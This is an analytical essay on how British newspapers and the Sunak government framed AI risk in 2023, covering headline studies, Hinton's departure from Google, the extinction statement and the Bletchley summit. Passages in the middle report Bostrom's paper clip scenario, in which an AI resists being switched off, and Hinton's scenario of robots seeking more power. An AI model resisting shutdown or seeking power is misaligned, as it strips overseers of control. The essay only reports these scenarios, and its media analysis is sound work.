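The software measured tone by calculating how closely the words in an article were associated with a list of positive and negative terms. The Guardian averaged −0.02, between the New York Times at −0.15 and Wired at 0.08, while Gizmodo was the most positive at 0.32. These scores are better for comparing outlets than for judging whether any one of them was fair. For example, "bias" was among the most frequent negative words, so an article about researchers reducing bias might still get a lower score.

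The Guardian's score is fairly far from the gloom McOwan described, but it comes from a single left-leaning paper. Nguyen and Hekman warn that centre-right outlets may frame AI differently. The Guardian was also the exception to the industry-led pattern in 2018, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the British press.

Across the four outlets, coverage became more critical over time. The researchers searched for references to four risks and found at least one in more than half of the articles. Biased data and discrimination came up in 931 articles, surveillance in 756, cybercrime or cyberwar in 621 and disinformation in 279. Extinction and loss of control were not on the list, so the search could not have detected them. *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data* (Nguyen, 2023), a later study of 5,423 British and American articles, used much the same four categories. Nguyen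 was studying the harms of data-driven technology, so leaving out extinction was reasonable. But because both studies left it out, neither can show how common the theme was.

The largest cluster in the 2022 study, with 691 articles, was "Robots in Culture", which covered fiction, the arts, and robots in society more generally. It may include some of The Guardian's stories about machines turning on people. Cellan-Jones told the Lords that dramas such as *Ex Machina* and *Humans* probably influenced public fears and excitement more than journalists could.

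In *AI anxiety?*, Wang, Downey and Yang compared AI coverage in nine newspapers from Britain, China and India between 2011 and 2022, using topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They found both utopian and dystopian narratives, as researchers have for earlier technologies, but this does not show which was more common in Britain. They also concluded that debates about AI tended to reflect each country's own priorities, hopes and fears. O'Connor's evidence is a British example, since it began with the country's poor productivity and how AI might improve it.

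### Favourable overall, but more critical each year

Findings that coverage was mostly positive and that it was becoming more critical may seem to conflict. They don't, because one describes the average over a period and the other describes the direction of change. Suppose a newspaper publishes 10 articles on AI in 2012 and 100 in 2019:

| Invented example | 2012 | 2019 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
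| Favourable articles | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Critical articles | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| Share favourable | 80% | 60% | 62% |

A researcher can correctly report that coverage was mostly favourable over the two years combined and that the critical share doubled from 20% to 40% between them. A reader who notices only the critical articles will have seen them increase from 2 to 40.

In Nguyen and Hekman's sample, AI coverage spread beyond research and culture. Their cluster on AI and governance grew from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Of the articles in that cluster, 69% mentioned biased data and 60% mentioned surveillance. This growth could lower the average tone of coverage without any reporter changing their views, because editors could keep running cheerful product stories while colleagues on other desks wrote about facial recognition.

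The same arithmetic may partly explain the disagreement in the Lords. Cellan-Jones was judging all the coverage, including stories about peach farmers. A scientist who mostly remembered the critical stories would have seen many more of them in 2017 than a few years earlier, even if they were still a minority.

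## How did headlines change in the six months after ChatGPT?

British headlines about AI became about five times as frequent between January and May 2023, and warnings were the most common kind. Nobody has counted how many of those warnings were about human extinction. A close reading of a few articles suggests that existential risk usually appeared in a passing quotation. On 31 May, existential risk was the lead story in three national newspapers, one day after the two main British studies of the period stopped collecting data.

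### Five times as many headlines

Roe and Perkins found 38 articles from January with a term such as "AI", "ChatGPT" or "Bard" in the headline, 133 from February, 127 from March, 178 from April and 195 from May. They first describe this as a fivefold increase, which matches the monthly counts, but in their conclusion they describe it as threefold.

The monthly number of headlines rose most sharply between January and February. In February, Google announced Bard and Microsoft added ChatGPT-like technology to its search engine, Bing. Roe and Perkins did not test what caused the rise, though some of the headlines they reproduce are about those two products. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause appeared in late March, after the monthly count had more than tripled. Warnings therefore probably did not start the rise, though they may have sustained coverage in April and May.

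The researchers sorted the headlines into six themes and left 32 unclassified.

| Theme | Headlines | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 | 37% | "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" (Daily Mail) |
| Explanation | 173 | 26% | "Microsoft adds ChatGPT-like tech into search engine Bing" (The Independent) |
| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13% | "Artificial intelligence 'will let us work four-day week', claims job expert" (Daily Star) |
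| Negative capabilities | 77 | 11% | "Mayor threatens to sue after ChatGPT claims he was jailed for bribery" (The Telegraph) |
| Experiment | 28 | 4% | "I made ChatGPT my secretary for a week – here's how it went" (The Telegraph) |
| Humour | 24 | 4% | A stand-up routine by ChatGPT about Grimsby and Cleethorpes (Grimsby Telegraph) |
| Unclassified | 32 | 5% | "Me, myself and AI" (Liverpool Echo) |

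The explanation headlines look most like the coverage of 2018. They were often about particular products or companies, and Roe and Perkins suggested that they might have been based on press releases. Some of the danger headlines also drew on companies. The Telegraph's "AI threatens 'significant harm', admits chatbot boss" reported what the head of OpenAI had told American senators. Roe and Perkins did not record what prompted each story or who its sources were, so they have no figure comparable to the Reuters Institute's 60%.

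They also wrote that the 2018 study had already found sensational coverage of existential threats. This misreads the study, which found that most coverage was routine.

### What counted as danger

Roe and Perkins classed a headline as "impending danger" if it used strong language about coming damage, disruption or other severe consequences. Their first example is about jobs. The 37% of headlines in this category is therefore close to an upper limit on the share about extinction, and the true share could be far lower.

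The Daily Star had the highest proportion of danger headlines, at 21 out of 42, but in some of these stories the threat came from people who used AI to do harm or had been influenced by it, rather than from machines escaping human control. In April, the paper's *Chatbot Terror Grooming Fears* (2023) reported a barrister's warning that chatbots might groom extremists into launching attacks. In May, its *Humans Are Evil Not AI* (2023) quoted an expert who feared malicious people more than rogue robots.

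On 19 May, the i led on government plans for rules to protect humanity from AI, while the Daily Mail led on BT's plan to replace 10,000 workers with it, according to a review of the day's papers in the Jersey Evening Post. A coder could reasonably put both stories under "impending danger", although the first is about a threat to humanity and the second is about job losses.

The boundary between danger and "negative capabilities" is also unclear. Roe and Perkins define negative capabilities in one place as ways of using AI for crime or harm, and in another as mistakes that AI has already made. They report that The Times had no headlines of this kind, but one of their three examples, about a chatbot failing a French philosophy exam, is from The Times. They acknowledge that their judgement may have biased the sorting, and they give no measure of how often two people sorting separately would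 have agreed. The gap between 37% for danger and 11% for negative capabilities would probably remain if some headlines were re-sorted, but small differences between newspapers might not.

We also cannot tell from the 37% whether warnings had become more common, because Roe and Perkins have no headlines from before ChatGPT and break the themes down by newspaper but not by month. Measuring a change requires research that covers the periods before and after the launch.

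*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* analyses 5,846 articles from 18 popular news websites. Five of the sites are British brands: the BBC, The Guardian, the Daily Mail, the Daily Mirror and The Sun, though the web address given for The Sun belongs to its American edition. The researchers used software to label the situations that sentences describe, such as somebody warning somebody else. Linguists call these labels "semantic frames", and they are much narrower than news frames in Entman's sense.

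The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% in the six months before ChatGPT to 44.8% in the six months after. The label for warnings became about three times as common. Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other judged it to be the source in 31% and 67.5%.

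Much of that increase came from coverage of particular misuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Mentions of vague threats, with no explanation of what AI might do, also roughly doubled. The number of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, the kind of system in most extinction scenarios, rose from 15 to 100, but their share stayed at about 1.9% because AI coverage as a whole grew at about the same rate.

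These results may not hold for Britain, because the researchers did not separate British sites from American and Indian ones. But they fit the British headlines, in which fraud, jobs and terrorism appeared alongside more general alarm.

### Left and right, national and regional

Roe and Perkins found no clear political divide in how newspapers presented AI. When their figures are combined, 38% of AI headlines in the three right-leaning titles warned of danger, compared with 36% in The Independent and the Daily Star together and 32% in The Guardian. The gap was wider between two right-leaning broadsheets, The Times (47%) and The Telegraph (34%).

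The researchers thought they saw a faint version of the 2018 divide, with The Guardian paying more attention to ethical problems. They cited its share of negative-capability headlines, which was 14%. But the share was higher at The Independent (19%) and the Daily Mail (23%), so the figures do not support even a faint divide. The figures may be too crude to show one. A headline about biased software and one about a chatbot giving a wrong answer would both count as negative, but only the first is about ethics in the sense Brennen's team meant.

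Headlines may have changed differently in national and regional papers. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) examined 1,682 headlines published between June 2022 and May 2023 in ten newspapers from Britain, Spain, France, Germany and the United States. Its measure of "AI anxiety" fell by 7% in the national papers after ChatGPT's release and rose by 61% in the regional ones. The British papers were The Guardian, where it fell by 6%, and the Manchester Evening News, where it rose by 16%.

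The measure combines nine features of a headline into a score from 0 to 10. For instance, a headline scores higher if AI is the subject of the sentence or does something human, or if the headline refers to the future or uses "you" or "we". Naming people and places lowers the score. A language model also checked each headline for fears such as machines replacing people or escaping human control.

Much of the anxiety measure concerns style. A playful headline that asks the reader a question can gain points, while a grim one that names Geoffrey Hinton can lose some, so The Guardian could have published more warnings and still scored lower. In the same study, emotion-detection software classified a larger share of headlines across the ten papers as negative after ChatGPT and a smaller share as positive, although most were still positive. The researchers built the anxiety measure partly because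 they considered such software unreliable for headlines.

AI headlines in the Manchester Evening News multiplied by 27, and the study's totals suggest that they seem to have risen from one before ChatGPT to 27 afterwards. If so, the 16% rise depends on the wording of a single headline. The Guardian's result is more reliable because it compares 54 earlier headlines with about 266 later ones.

The 61% rise for regional papers is also hard to trust. The researchers discuss figures for four of the five papers, and none rose by more than 59%. The regional average can rise faster than the individual papers' scores if each paper's share of the headlines changes. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish paper with the lowest anxiety score of the ten, supplied roughly three-quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT but only about a third afterwards. That shift would have raised the regional average even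 if every paper had kept writing headlines in the same way.

Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms new to the subject lacked the expertise to cover it calmly. The loss of specialist reporters makes this plausible, but the British part of their sample can't establish it. Roe and Perkins's figures offer only slight support. Danger headlines made up 40% of their "other" category, against 36% in the six larger titles. That category included many regional papers but also The Sun, so it is not a purely regional sample.

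### Existential risk inside the articles

Headlines alone do not show how articles treated warnings. For *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) looked at the articles themselves. She searched British newspapers from 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023 for AI and related terms together with words such as "extinction", "doomsday", "rogue" or "superintelligence". The search returned 423 articles. After removing accidental matches, she had 196 from 33 newspapers, with a peak in May.

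Nearly half of the articles came from three titles: the Daily Mail with 32, The Independent with 31 and The Guardian with 30. The Daily Mirror, the Daily Express and Metro had one each, so someone who read only one of those papers could easily have missed the subject. Horváthová used a broad definition, counting articles about autonomous weapons and about AI "taking control" as well as those about extinction.

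The Mail's total casts some doubt on Roe and Perkins's figures for the same newspaper. They found only 31 Daily Mail headlines about AI of any kind, yet Horváthová found 32 articles touching on existential risk. Part of the gap arises because an article can discuss AI without mentioning it in the headline, but a site as busy as MailOnline probably still ran more than 31 AI headlines in five months.

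Most of the 196 articles mentioned existential risk only in passing, and relatively few made it their main subject. Horváthová gives no numbers, but the finding deserves some weight because it goes against what she expected. She took up the topic because the news seemed to focus on distant apocalyptic futures. She also says that she is left-wing, doubts the media's independence from powerful interests, and opposes discourse about "distant and abstract potential outcomes of AI".

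Her views matter more in the second part of the dissertation, a critical discourse analysis of five articles. She added articles until new ones stopped raising new themes, so she chose them for their variety. One of the five rejects existential risk, but this does not mean that a fifth of British articles did.

In an article of about 2,000 words on 29 March, the Daily Mail asked whether AI could destroy humanity. Horváthová points to words such as "sinister" and "catastrophic", to the description of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as "tech world luminaries", and to phrases that make software sound as if it acts by itself. The Independent published a short report on the extinction statement, quoting AI industry leaders without asking what they might gain from the warning.

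Two of the articles argued against panic. In The Guardian, the novelist Stephen Marche called talk of the apocalypse silly and a form of advertising for AI companies. Horváthová noticed that Marche nonetheless ended by describing AI as an "alien" that even its engineers did not fully understand. In The Times, John Tasioulas and Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford proposed six ways to contain AI and warned against over-regulation. Shadbolt, who had warned in 2015 that simple programs could become an existential risk, now told readers that humans were still in control. Horváthová objected that the two professors put too much responsibility on consumers and too little on the companies.

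The fifth article, from The Herald in Scotland, mentioned an "existential threat" only because Rishi Sunak had discussed one with the heads of AI companies. It then turned to disinformation and to what AI might do for Scotland's life sciences industry.

From these five, Horváthová concluded that articles usually raise existential risk by quoting somebody influential, then move on to another subject. Readers learn that the person is frightened but not how the catastrophe would happen. This fits the larger study of news websites, which found that labels for statements and for people in leadership positions became more common after ChatGPT, as did vague threats.

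The Daily Mail article, the most sensational of the five in her sample, is a partial exception because it included an account of how disaster could come about. It described the paper clip problem, a thought experiment associated with Nick Bostrom. An AI whose only goal is to make paper clips might resist being switched off and might use up everything people need to live, without any intent to harm them.

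Readers can check the words Horváthová quotes, but her claims about whose interests the articles served need more care. She faults the articles for not mentioning effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded work on AI risk. Some of the links she draws are wrong. For example, she names Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute, but Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded it.

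### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Journalists had plenty of influential people to quote that spring. Two weeks after the Financial Times published Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI", Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google. Hinton was a British-born computer scientist whose research on neural networks had helped make systems like ChatGPT possible, and newspapers often called him the "godfather" of AI. The New York Times broke the story on 1 May, and the BBC interviewed him the same day.

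British outlets disagreed about what Hinton was warning against when he left Google. According to Sharecast News' *Tuesday newspaper round-up* (2023), The Guardian's report on 2 May was about fake information online and the upheaval AI might bring to jobs. The Guardian's print edition the next day carried the headline *Godfather of AI Leaves Google to Speak Freely About Misinformation* (2023). The Independent titled a video *AI 'godfather' warns of 'existential risk' of robotic intelligence after quitting Google*, presenting the same resignation as a warning about humanity's future. Hinton had raised both concerns, so neither headline was false, but in Entman's terms they defined different problems. A rule on labelling fake videos, for example, would help with misinformation but not with existential risk.

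The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* included an argument about how the danger might arise, which Horváthová had found missing from most of the articles she studied. Asked about "bad actors", Hinton described a "nightmare scenario" in which Vladimir Putin gave robots the ability to set their own sub-goals, and the robots might then decide that they needed more power. He also explained that many copies of a digital system can learn separately and share what they learn instantly.

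The article also included Hinton's caveats. He expected AI to bring many more benefits than risks in the shorter term and did not think people should stop developing it. He admitted that he had made his decision partly because he was 75 and it was time to retire. The BBC itself wrote the most dramatic line, ending the article by telling readers that "we are on a speeding train right now" and that the train might one day start building its own tracks.

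A BBC article also described ChatGPT as part of "the rise of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, while explaining that it could give only text answers. In 2020 Brennen and colleagues had worried that readers would piece together an exaggerated picture of general intelligence from many separate stories, but this article presented one on its own.

Hinton's resignation did not dominate the front pages. The Independent's *What the papers say* (2023), a review of the 2 May editions, listed the coming coronation, nursing strikes and a rescued American bank among the main stories. It did not mention Hinton, though it may have left out smaller front-page items. The resignation was still drawing comment ten days later, when Naughton (2023), in his Guardian Weekly column *Careful what you wish for*, described Hinton as having "lobbed a grenade" into the world of AI research.

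### The extinction statement

On Tuesday 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the signatories included Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others.

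The one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk was easy to report. It was short enough to print in full, compared AI with two familiar dangers, and had well-known signatories who were warning about their own industry. Journalists had little else to report, because the statement did not explain how AI could cause extinction or how likely this was.

The BBC's *Artificial Intelligence Could Lead to Extinction, Experts Warn* (2023) said near the top that others thought the fears were overblown, then listed possible disasters from the organisation's website, a list Nerlich reproduces. People could use drug-discovery tools to make chemical weapons, misinformation could destabilise society, power over AI could pass to a few oppressive regimes, and humans could become helplessly dependent on machines, as in the film *Wall-E*. Only the first obviously involves mass killing, so most of the list described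 dangers other than the extinction in the headline.

The next morning's front pages are described in two reviews, the BBC's *'Covid cover-up' and 'AI extinction fears'* and Guernsey Press' *What the papers say* (2023). Three of the twelve national papers covered between them led on the statement:

- The Times: "AI pioneers fear extinction"
- Daily Mail: "A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'"
- The i: "AI creators fear the extinction of humanity"

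Four others, including The Guardian and The Telegraph, led on a row about Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages and the Covid-19 inquiry. The Daily Star, which had a high share of danger headlines, led on a beluga whale that the Russians were thought to have trained as a spy.

All three headlines were more vivid than the statement. The phrase the Mail put in quotation marks does not appear in the statement, although British headline writers often put paraphrases in quotation marks. A socialist column, *Cooking the Books 1*, complained that The Times reported experts warning that AI could lead to extinction, when the sentence they signed only called for reducing the risk. The difference is small, since people who call for reducing a risk presumably think it exists. The column made a stronger point when it said that the statement left readers to guess what the risk was.

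The articles were less one-sided than the headlines. The i listed weapons of mass destruction, unstable governments and censorship among the signatories' concerns. The Times quoted Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, who thought that AI could cause "huge destruction short of existential risk" and that the focus on extinction was a distraction. Nerlich records that on 4 June the Cambridge astronomer Martin Rees told readers of The Independent that AI posed a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not mean the death of humanity.

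## Did the Sunak government lead the press or follow it?

The government at first followed the press in raising alarm about AI, then began to make AI news of its own. AI headlines multiplied between January and May 2023, and more than a third of them contained warnings of danger, while ministers were still describing the technology mainly as a source of growth. None of the government's main statements that year mentioned "existential threats" until 24 May. It is hard to say whether newspapers changed ministers' minds, because the same scientists and company heads were talking to both.

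### From "AI superpower" to "existential threats"

An earlier prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked the United Nations General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues point out that no policy immediately followed.

The Sunak government's white paper of 29 March 2023 was much less colourful. In its foreword Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote that leaving the European Union had freed Britain to become "an AI superpower". The paper proposed to regulate uses of AI through existing regulators. Foundation models are general-purpose systems, trained on huge amounts of data, that power products such as ChatGPT. The paper called specific action on them "premature".

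Some parliamentarians were already more worried than ministers. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause and argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, predicted that the white paper would amount to "toothless exhortation" by regulators. In April the government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, but the taskforce's stated purpose was to secure British capabilities and get "safe and reliable" models widely adopted.

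On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The statement does not attribute those words to Sunak or anyone else, and most of it concerns opportunities and co-operation. By 9.47 that evening The Independent had published Blewett's *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears* (2023) online, with the last risk in the official list placed first in the headline.

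Accounts of the meeting differ over who took the initiative. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), two people with knowledge of the meeting say Sunak surprised the visitors by turning from the economy to the risks of AI. He reportedly asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety did not publish its extinction statement until 30 May, six days later. The three men may already have signed it, or TIME's sources may have conflated two events. Ritchie and colleagues attribute more of the initiative to the companies, and write that company leaders argued Britain could lead an international summit.

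The UK Government cited the statement almost at once. Its press release of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), said experts had warned "last week" about AI's potential to endanger humanity. This is the clearest documentary sign that the government was responding to an outside warning. However, the press release did not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and it gave a good deal of space to scholarships, the size of the British AI industry and a new European headquarters for the American software company Palantir.

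Apart from Sunak, everyone the press release quoted worked for a company: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft or Faculty, a British AI firm. A reporter who relied on it would have had a government announcement to report and mostly industry sources, a pattern the Reuters Institute's researchers had already described. The press release did not use the word "existential", but Nerlich records that The Times put it in a headline: "US will join Sunak summit to rein in 'existential' AI risk".

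### From the Financial Times to the taskforce

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, wrote about the dangers of AI in a newspaper and was working on them for the government about two months later. His *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), which the Financial Times published in April, begins at a London dinner party. A researcher there was asked how far away artificial general intelligence was and replied that it was "possible from now onwards". Hogarth went home and thought about a four-year-old asleep there. His shock turned to anger that a few private companies were making decisions about the technology without democratic oversight.

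The essay made an argument, unlike most of the articles Horváthová studied. Hogarth explained that companies could make models more capable without understanding how they worked. Fewer than 100 people at the leading laboratories were researching alignment, the problem of giving AI goals that match human values. Alignment researchers made up about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's. As a remedy, Hogarth imagined an "Island", a highly secure facility that would be the only legal place to try to build "God-like" AI. Developers could sell such a system outside the facility only after proving it safe.

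Hogarth was also an industry source. In the essay, he disclosed a personal investment in Anthropic and more than 50 investments in AI start-ups, and predicted that leading developers would welcome government intervention. He argued for tackling present harms alongside future ones.

On 18 June the government made Hogarth chair of the taskforce, reporting directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. The announcement, the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, praises Hogarth's annual report on AI, commercial experience and connections across the industry, but does not mention the recent essay. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) describes the essay as viral and the appointment as following it, without saying that one led to the other. Ministers might have chosen such a well-connected investor without the essay, but they must have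 known what it said and evidently were not put off by it.

The government appointed Hogarth and shared some of his essay's urgency, but the taskforce did not adopt the Island, the essay's most drastic proposal. Hogarth told TIME that the taskforce would prioritise nearer risks, such as cyberattacks and the design of dangerous pathogens. He worked unpaid and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe.

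### Two years to "kill many humans"

With Matt Clifford's interview, the story moved in the other direction, from government to the press. Clifford, an investor advising Sunak on the taskforce, appeared on TalkTV on Monday 5 June. McShane's *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and ‘kill many humans’* (2023), written for the radio station LBC, includes enough of the interview to separate three things Clifford said.

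Clifford placed a two-year timescale for machines overtaking human intelligence at the "bullish end of the spectrum", which made it an optimistic guess about the speed of progress rather than a firm forecast. Clifford also said that people could already use AI to devise biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, and that models expected within two years could create threats that "could kill many humans – not all humans". When asked for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, Clifford replied, "I think it is not zero."

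The two-year warning was therefore about what people might be able to do with the models. It was not a prediction that AI would kill anybody by June 2025, let alone on its own.

The first version on LBC's website, published at 11.14 that night, kept close to this meaning. Its headline was *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), followed by "within two years". McShane's headline the next morning still mentioned weapons. The Independent's headline, *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser*, left them out and described AI itself as the potential killer. *AI systems could kill many humans in two years without regulation* (2023), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, also removed the quotation marks.

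The Independent's article did include "not all humans" and the remark about the bullish end of the spectrum, so people who read the whole article could correct the impression the headline gave. It was less careful with another member of the government, Paul Scully, the minister for technology and the digital economy. The article opened with Scully warning that AI could create a "dystopia", but he had told a conference that both dystopian and utopian futures were possible, and that talking only about a "Terminator-style scenario" would mean missing the good that AI was already doing.

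Clifford thought the headlines did not reflect the views he had expressed in the interview, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*. In a tweet quoted in *AI could kill many humans in next two years warns Sunak adviser*, from the technology news site Verdict, he called the short-term and long-term risks "real" but wrote that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". He objected to the emphasis of the coverage but withdrew nothing he had said. Verdict also misreported his estimate of the chance of extinction as "zero".

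The headline spread further than the tweet. Nerlich describes a cartoon from that month in which two men in a pub agree that if AI could kill humans within two years, they can at least stop worrying about climate change.

### "Frontier" replaces "foundation model"

The Foundation Model Taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce by 7 September, when the technology department published *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), its first progress report on Hogarth's team. The two terms have different meanings. In June the government had defined foundation models by how developers build them and by their usefulness for tasks "across the economy". Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), a law firm's summary of the papers published before the summit, quotes a definition that requires a frontier model to match or exceed the capabilities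 of "today's most advanced models". A small, cheap language model could therefore be a foundation model while falling far short of the frontier.

The government shifted the taskforce's focus before renaming it. In April it had stressed adoption, but by the time it appointed Hogarth it was promising "vital AI safety research".

Ritchie and colleagues trace the word "frontier" to policy researchers, who wanted to regulate the few models powerful enough to pose severe risks and leave most AI companies alone. Critics replied that this would concentrate power and direct attention to speculative dangers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft meanwhile called their new industry body the Frontier Model Forum. The UK Government announced the summit venue in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, promising talks on safety "at the frontier of AI technology", which gave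 reporters the phrase along with the place and date. On this part of the vocabulary, British journalists were following researchers, companies and government.

Ministers were still promoting AI on 19 September, when their statement to Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), paired "enormous opportunities" with "significant new risks". But a month later, in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported for Bloomberg that Sunak wanted governments at the summit to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". That phrase covers more than extinction, since a terrorist attack can also be catastrophic. Norton Rose Fulbright found a similarly broad range of risks in the discussion papers of 26 October, from artificial general intelligence threatening human existence to deepfakes undermining trust in online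 information.

### The warning and the reassurance

Sunak spoke at the Royal Society on the day those papers came out. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) starts with an AI project at Moorfields Eye Hospital and then goes through the dangers, from chemical and biological weapons to terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse. After these, Sunak raised the possibility, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", that humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then read out the whole extinction statement.

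Sunak immediately added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be so serious and because many of the technology's biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. He relied on the companies' authority here, while insisting in the same speech that they should not mark "their own homework".

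The government's position on regulation had changed little since March. It chose "not to rush to regulate", because it favoured innovation and could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. Sunak instead announced the AI Safety Institute and proposed an international panel of experts, modelled loosely on the one for climate change. In seven months the government had gone from calling action on foundation models premature to quoting a warning of extinction, but it still had no plan to bind the companies by law.

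Journalists could take very different stories from this speech:

- HuffPost UK's *Humanity Could 'Lose Control' Of Artificial Intelligence, Warns Rishi Sunak* led on the warning. When it quoted the sentence about losing control, it began after the words "in the most unlikely but extreme cases".
- Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opened with the reassurance, that the risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over. It added experts' complaints that the government was neglecting harms AI was already causing.
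- Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023) took its headline from the extinction statement, but reported that Sunak did not want to be "alarmist".
- In the Spectator, Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for the Prime Minister.

HuffPost's quotation made the danger sound more likely than Sunak had. But he had read out the word "extinction" himself a week before hosting the Bletchley summit, and could have expected the press to repeat it.

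### The order of events

Putting the newspapers and the government side by side makes the sequence easier to judge.

| 2023 | In the news | From the government |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | The Daily Mail asks whether AI could destroy humanity | White paper on "pro-innovation" regulation |
| April | Hogarth's essay in the Financial Times | £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 1 to 3 May | Hinton's departure from Google | |
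| 19 May | The i leads on government plans for rules to protect humanity | |
| 24 May | Evening story on "existential threats" | Statement on the meeting with company heads |
| 30 and 31 May | The extinction statement and three front pages | |
| 5 to 7 June | Headlines from Clifford's interview | Announcement of the summit |
| 26 October | Reports of Sunak's speech | Discussion papers and the speech |

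The top row is the most telling because it shows that on the day the government published a document about growth, the Mail was already asking about the end of humanity. Warnings almost certainly became more frequent as AI headlines multiplied that spring, although Roe and Perkins give no monthly figures for them. Indexing to government alone cannot explain this, and indexing to companies fits better because many of the people giving warnings ran AI firms or had worked for them.

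The order of events doesn't prove that the press moved the government. Sunak could hear the company heads' warnings in person, and the June press release cited experts, not newspapers. News coverage may have made the subject feel urgent in Downing Street, but the published evidence for that rests mostly on timing.

When the government took up AI risk, reporters gained specific events to write about, from the Downing Street meeting to the Royal Society speech, and could plan for some of them. AI risk also became a subject for political journalists. The Independent put the May meeting in its politics section, and its report on Clifford covered Sunak's plans for Washington and Labour's wish to license developers of advanced AI. In The Times, the former Conservative leader William Hague argued for joint regulation with the United States. The size of the change is unknown because nobody seems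 to have counted how much of the reporting moved to political desks, and the main headline counts stop in May.

The government's backing could also make the evidence for the warnings look stronger than it was. In May newspapers reported a one-sentence statement signed by experts. Ministers cited it in June, Sunak read it out in a speech in October, and newspapers then reported that the Prime Minister was warning of extinction. A reader who followed the coverage would have seen the claim several times, from increasingly official sources, without learning more about how extinction might happen. The intelligence assessment published with the speech was new, but Sunak cited the experts' statement, not the assessment, to support the warning about extinction.

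### Why did Sunak take it up?

Some critics thought the companies had captured the government. Matt Clifford, who helped to run the summit for Sunak, led the investment firm Entrepreneur First. According to *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, the firm had raised £130 million the year before from investors including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* also lists Hassabis as a backer. Hassabis was the head of DeepMind, one of the laboratories under discussion. The connection was worth reporting because it shows access and a possible conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that Hassabis used it to change policy, and a firm that invests in start-ups has no obvious interest in frightening people about AI.

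There is better evidence that the companies had power over what happened next. In June Sunak announced that the three laboratories would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME, officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it. The companies would not consider it, and officials dropped the request once it became clear they could run their tests through a chat interface. TIME calls the episode an early lesson in who held the power, since officials believed their access depended on staying on good terms with the laboratories.

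Another account gives the main role to effective altruists and others convinced of the danger. The best-known version is Clarke's Politico article, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. The Citizens cites this article, so the two are not independent sources. The Citizens also cites a grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. Shared funders and friends can explain how an idea reached Downing Street, but they less easily explain why it got there in 2023, even though researchers in Oxford and Cambridge had been making the case for a decade. The obvious change by then was the release of ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it.

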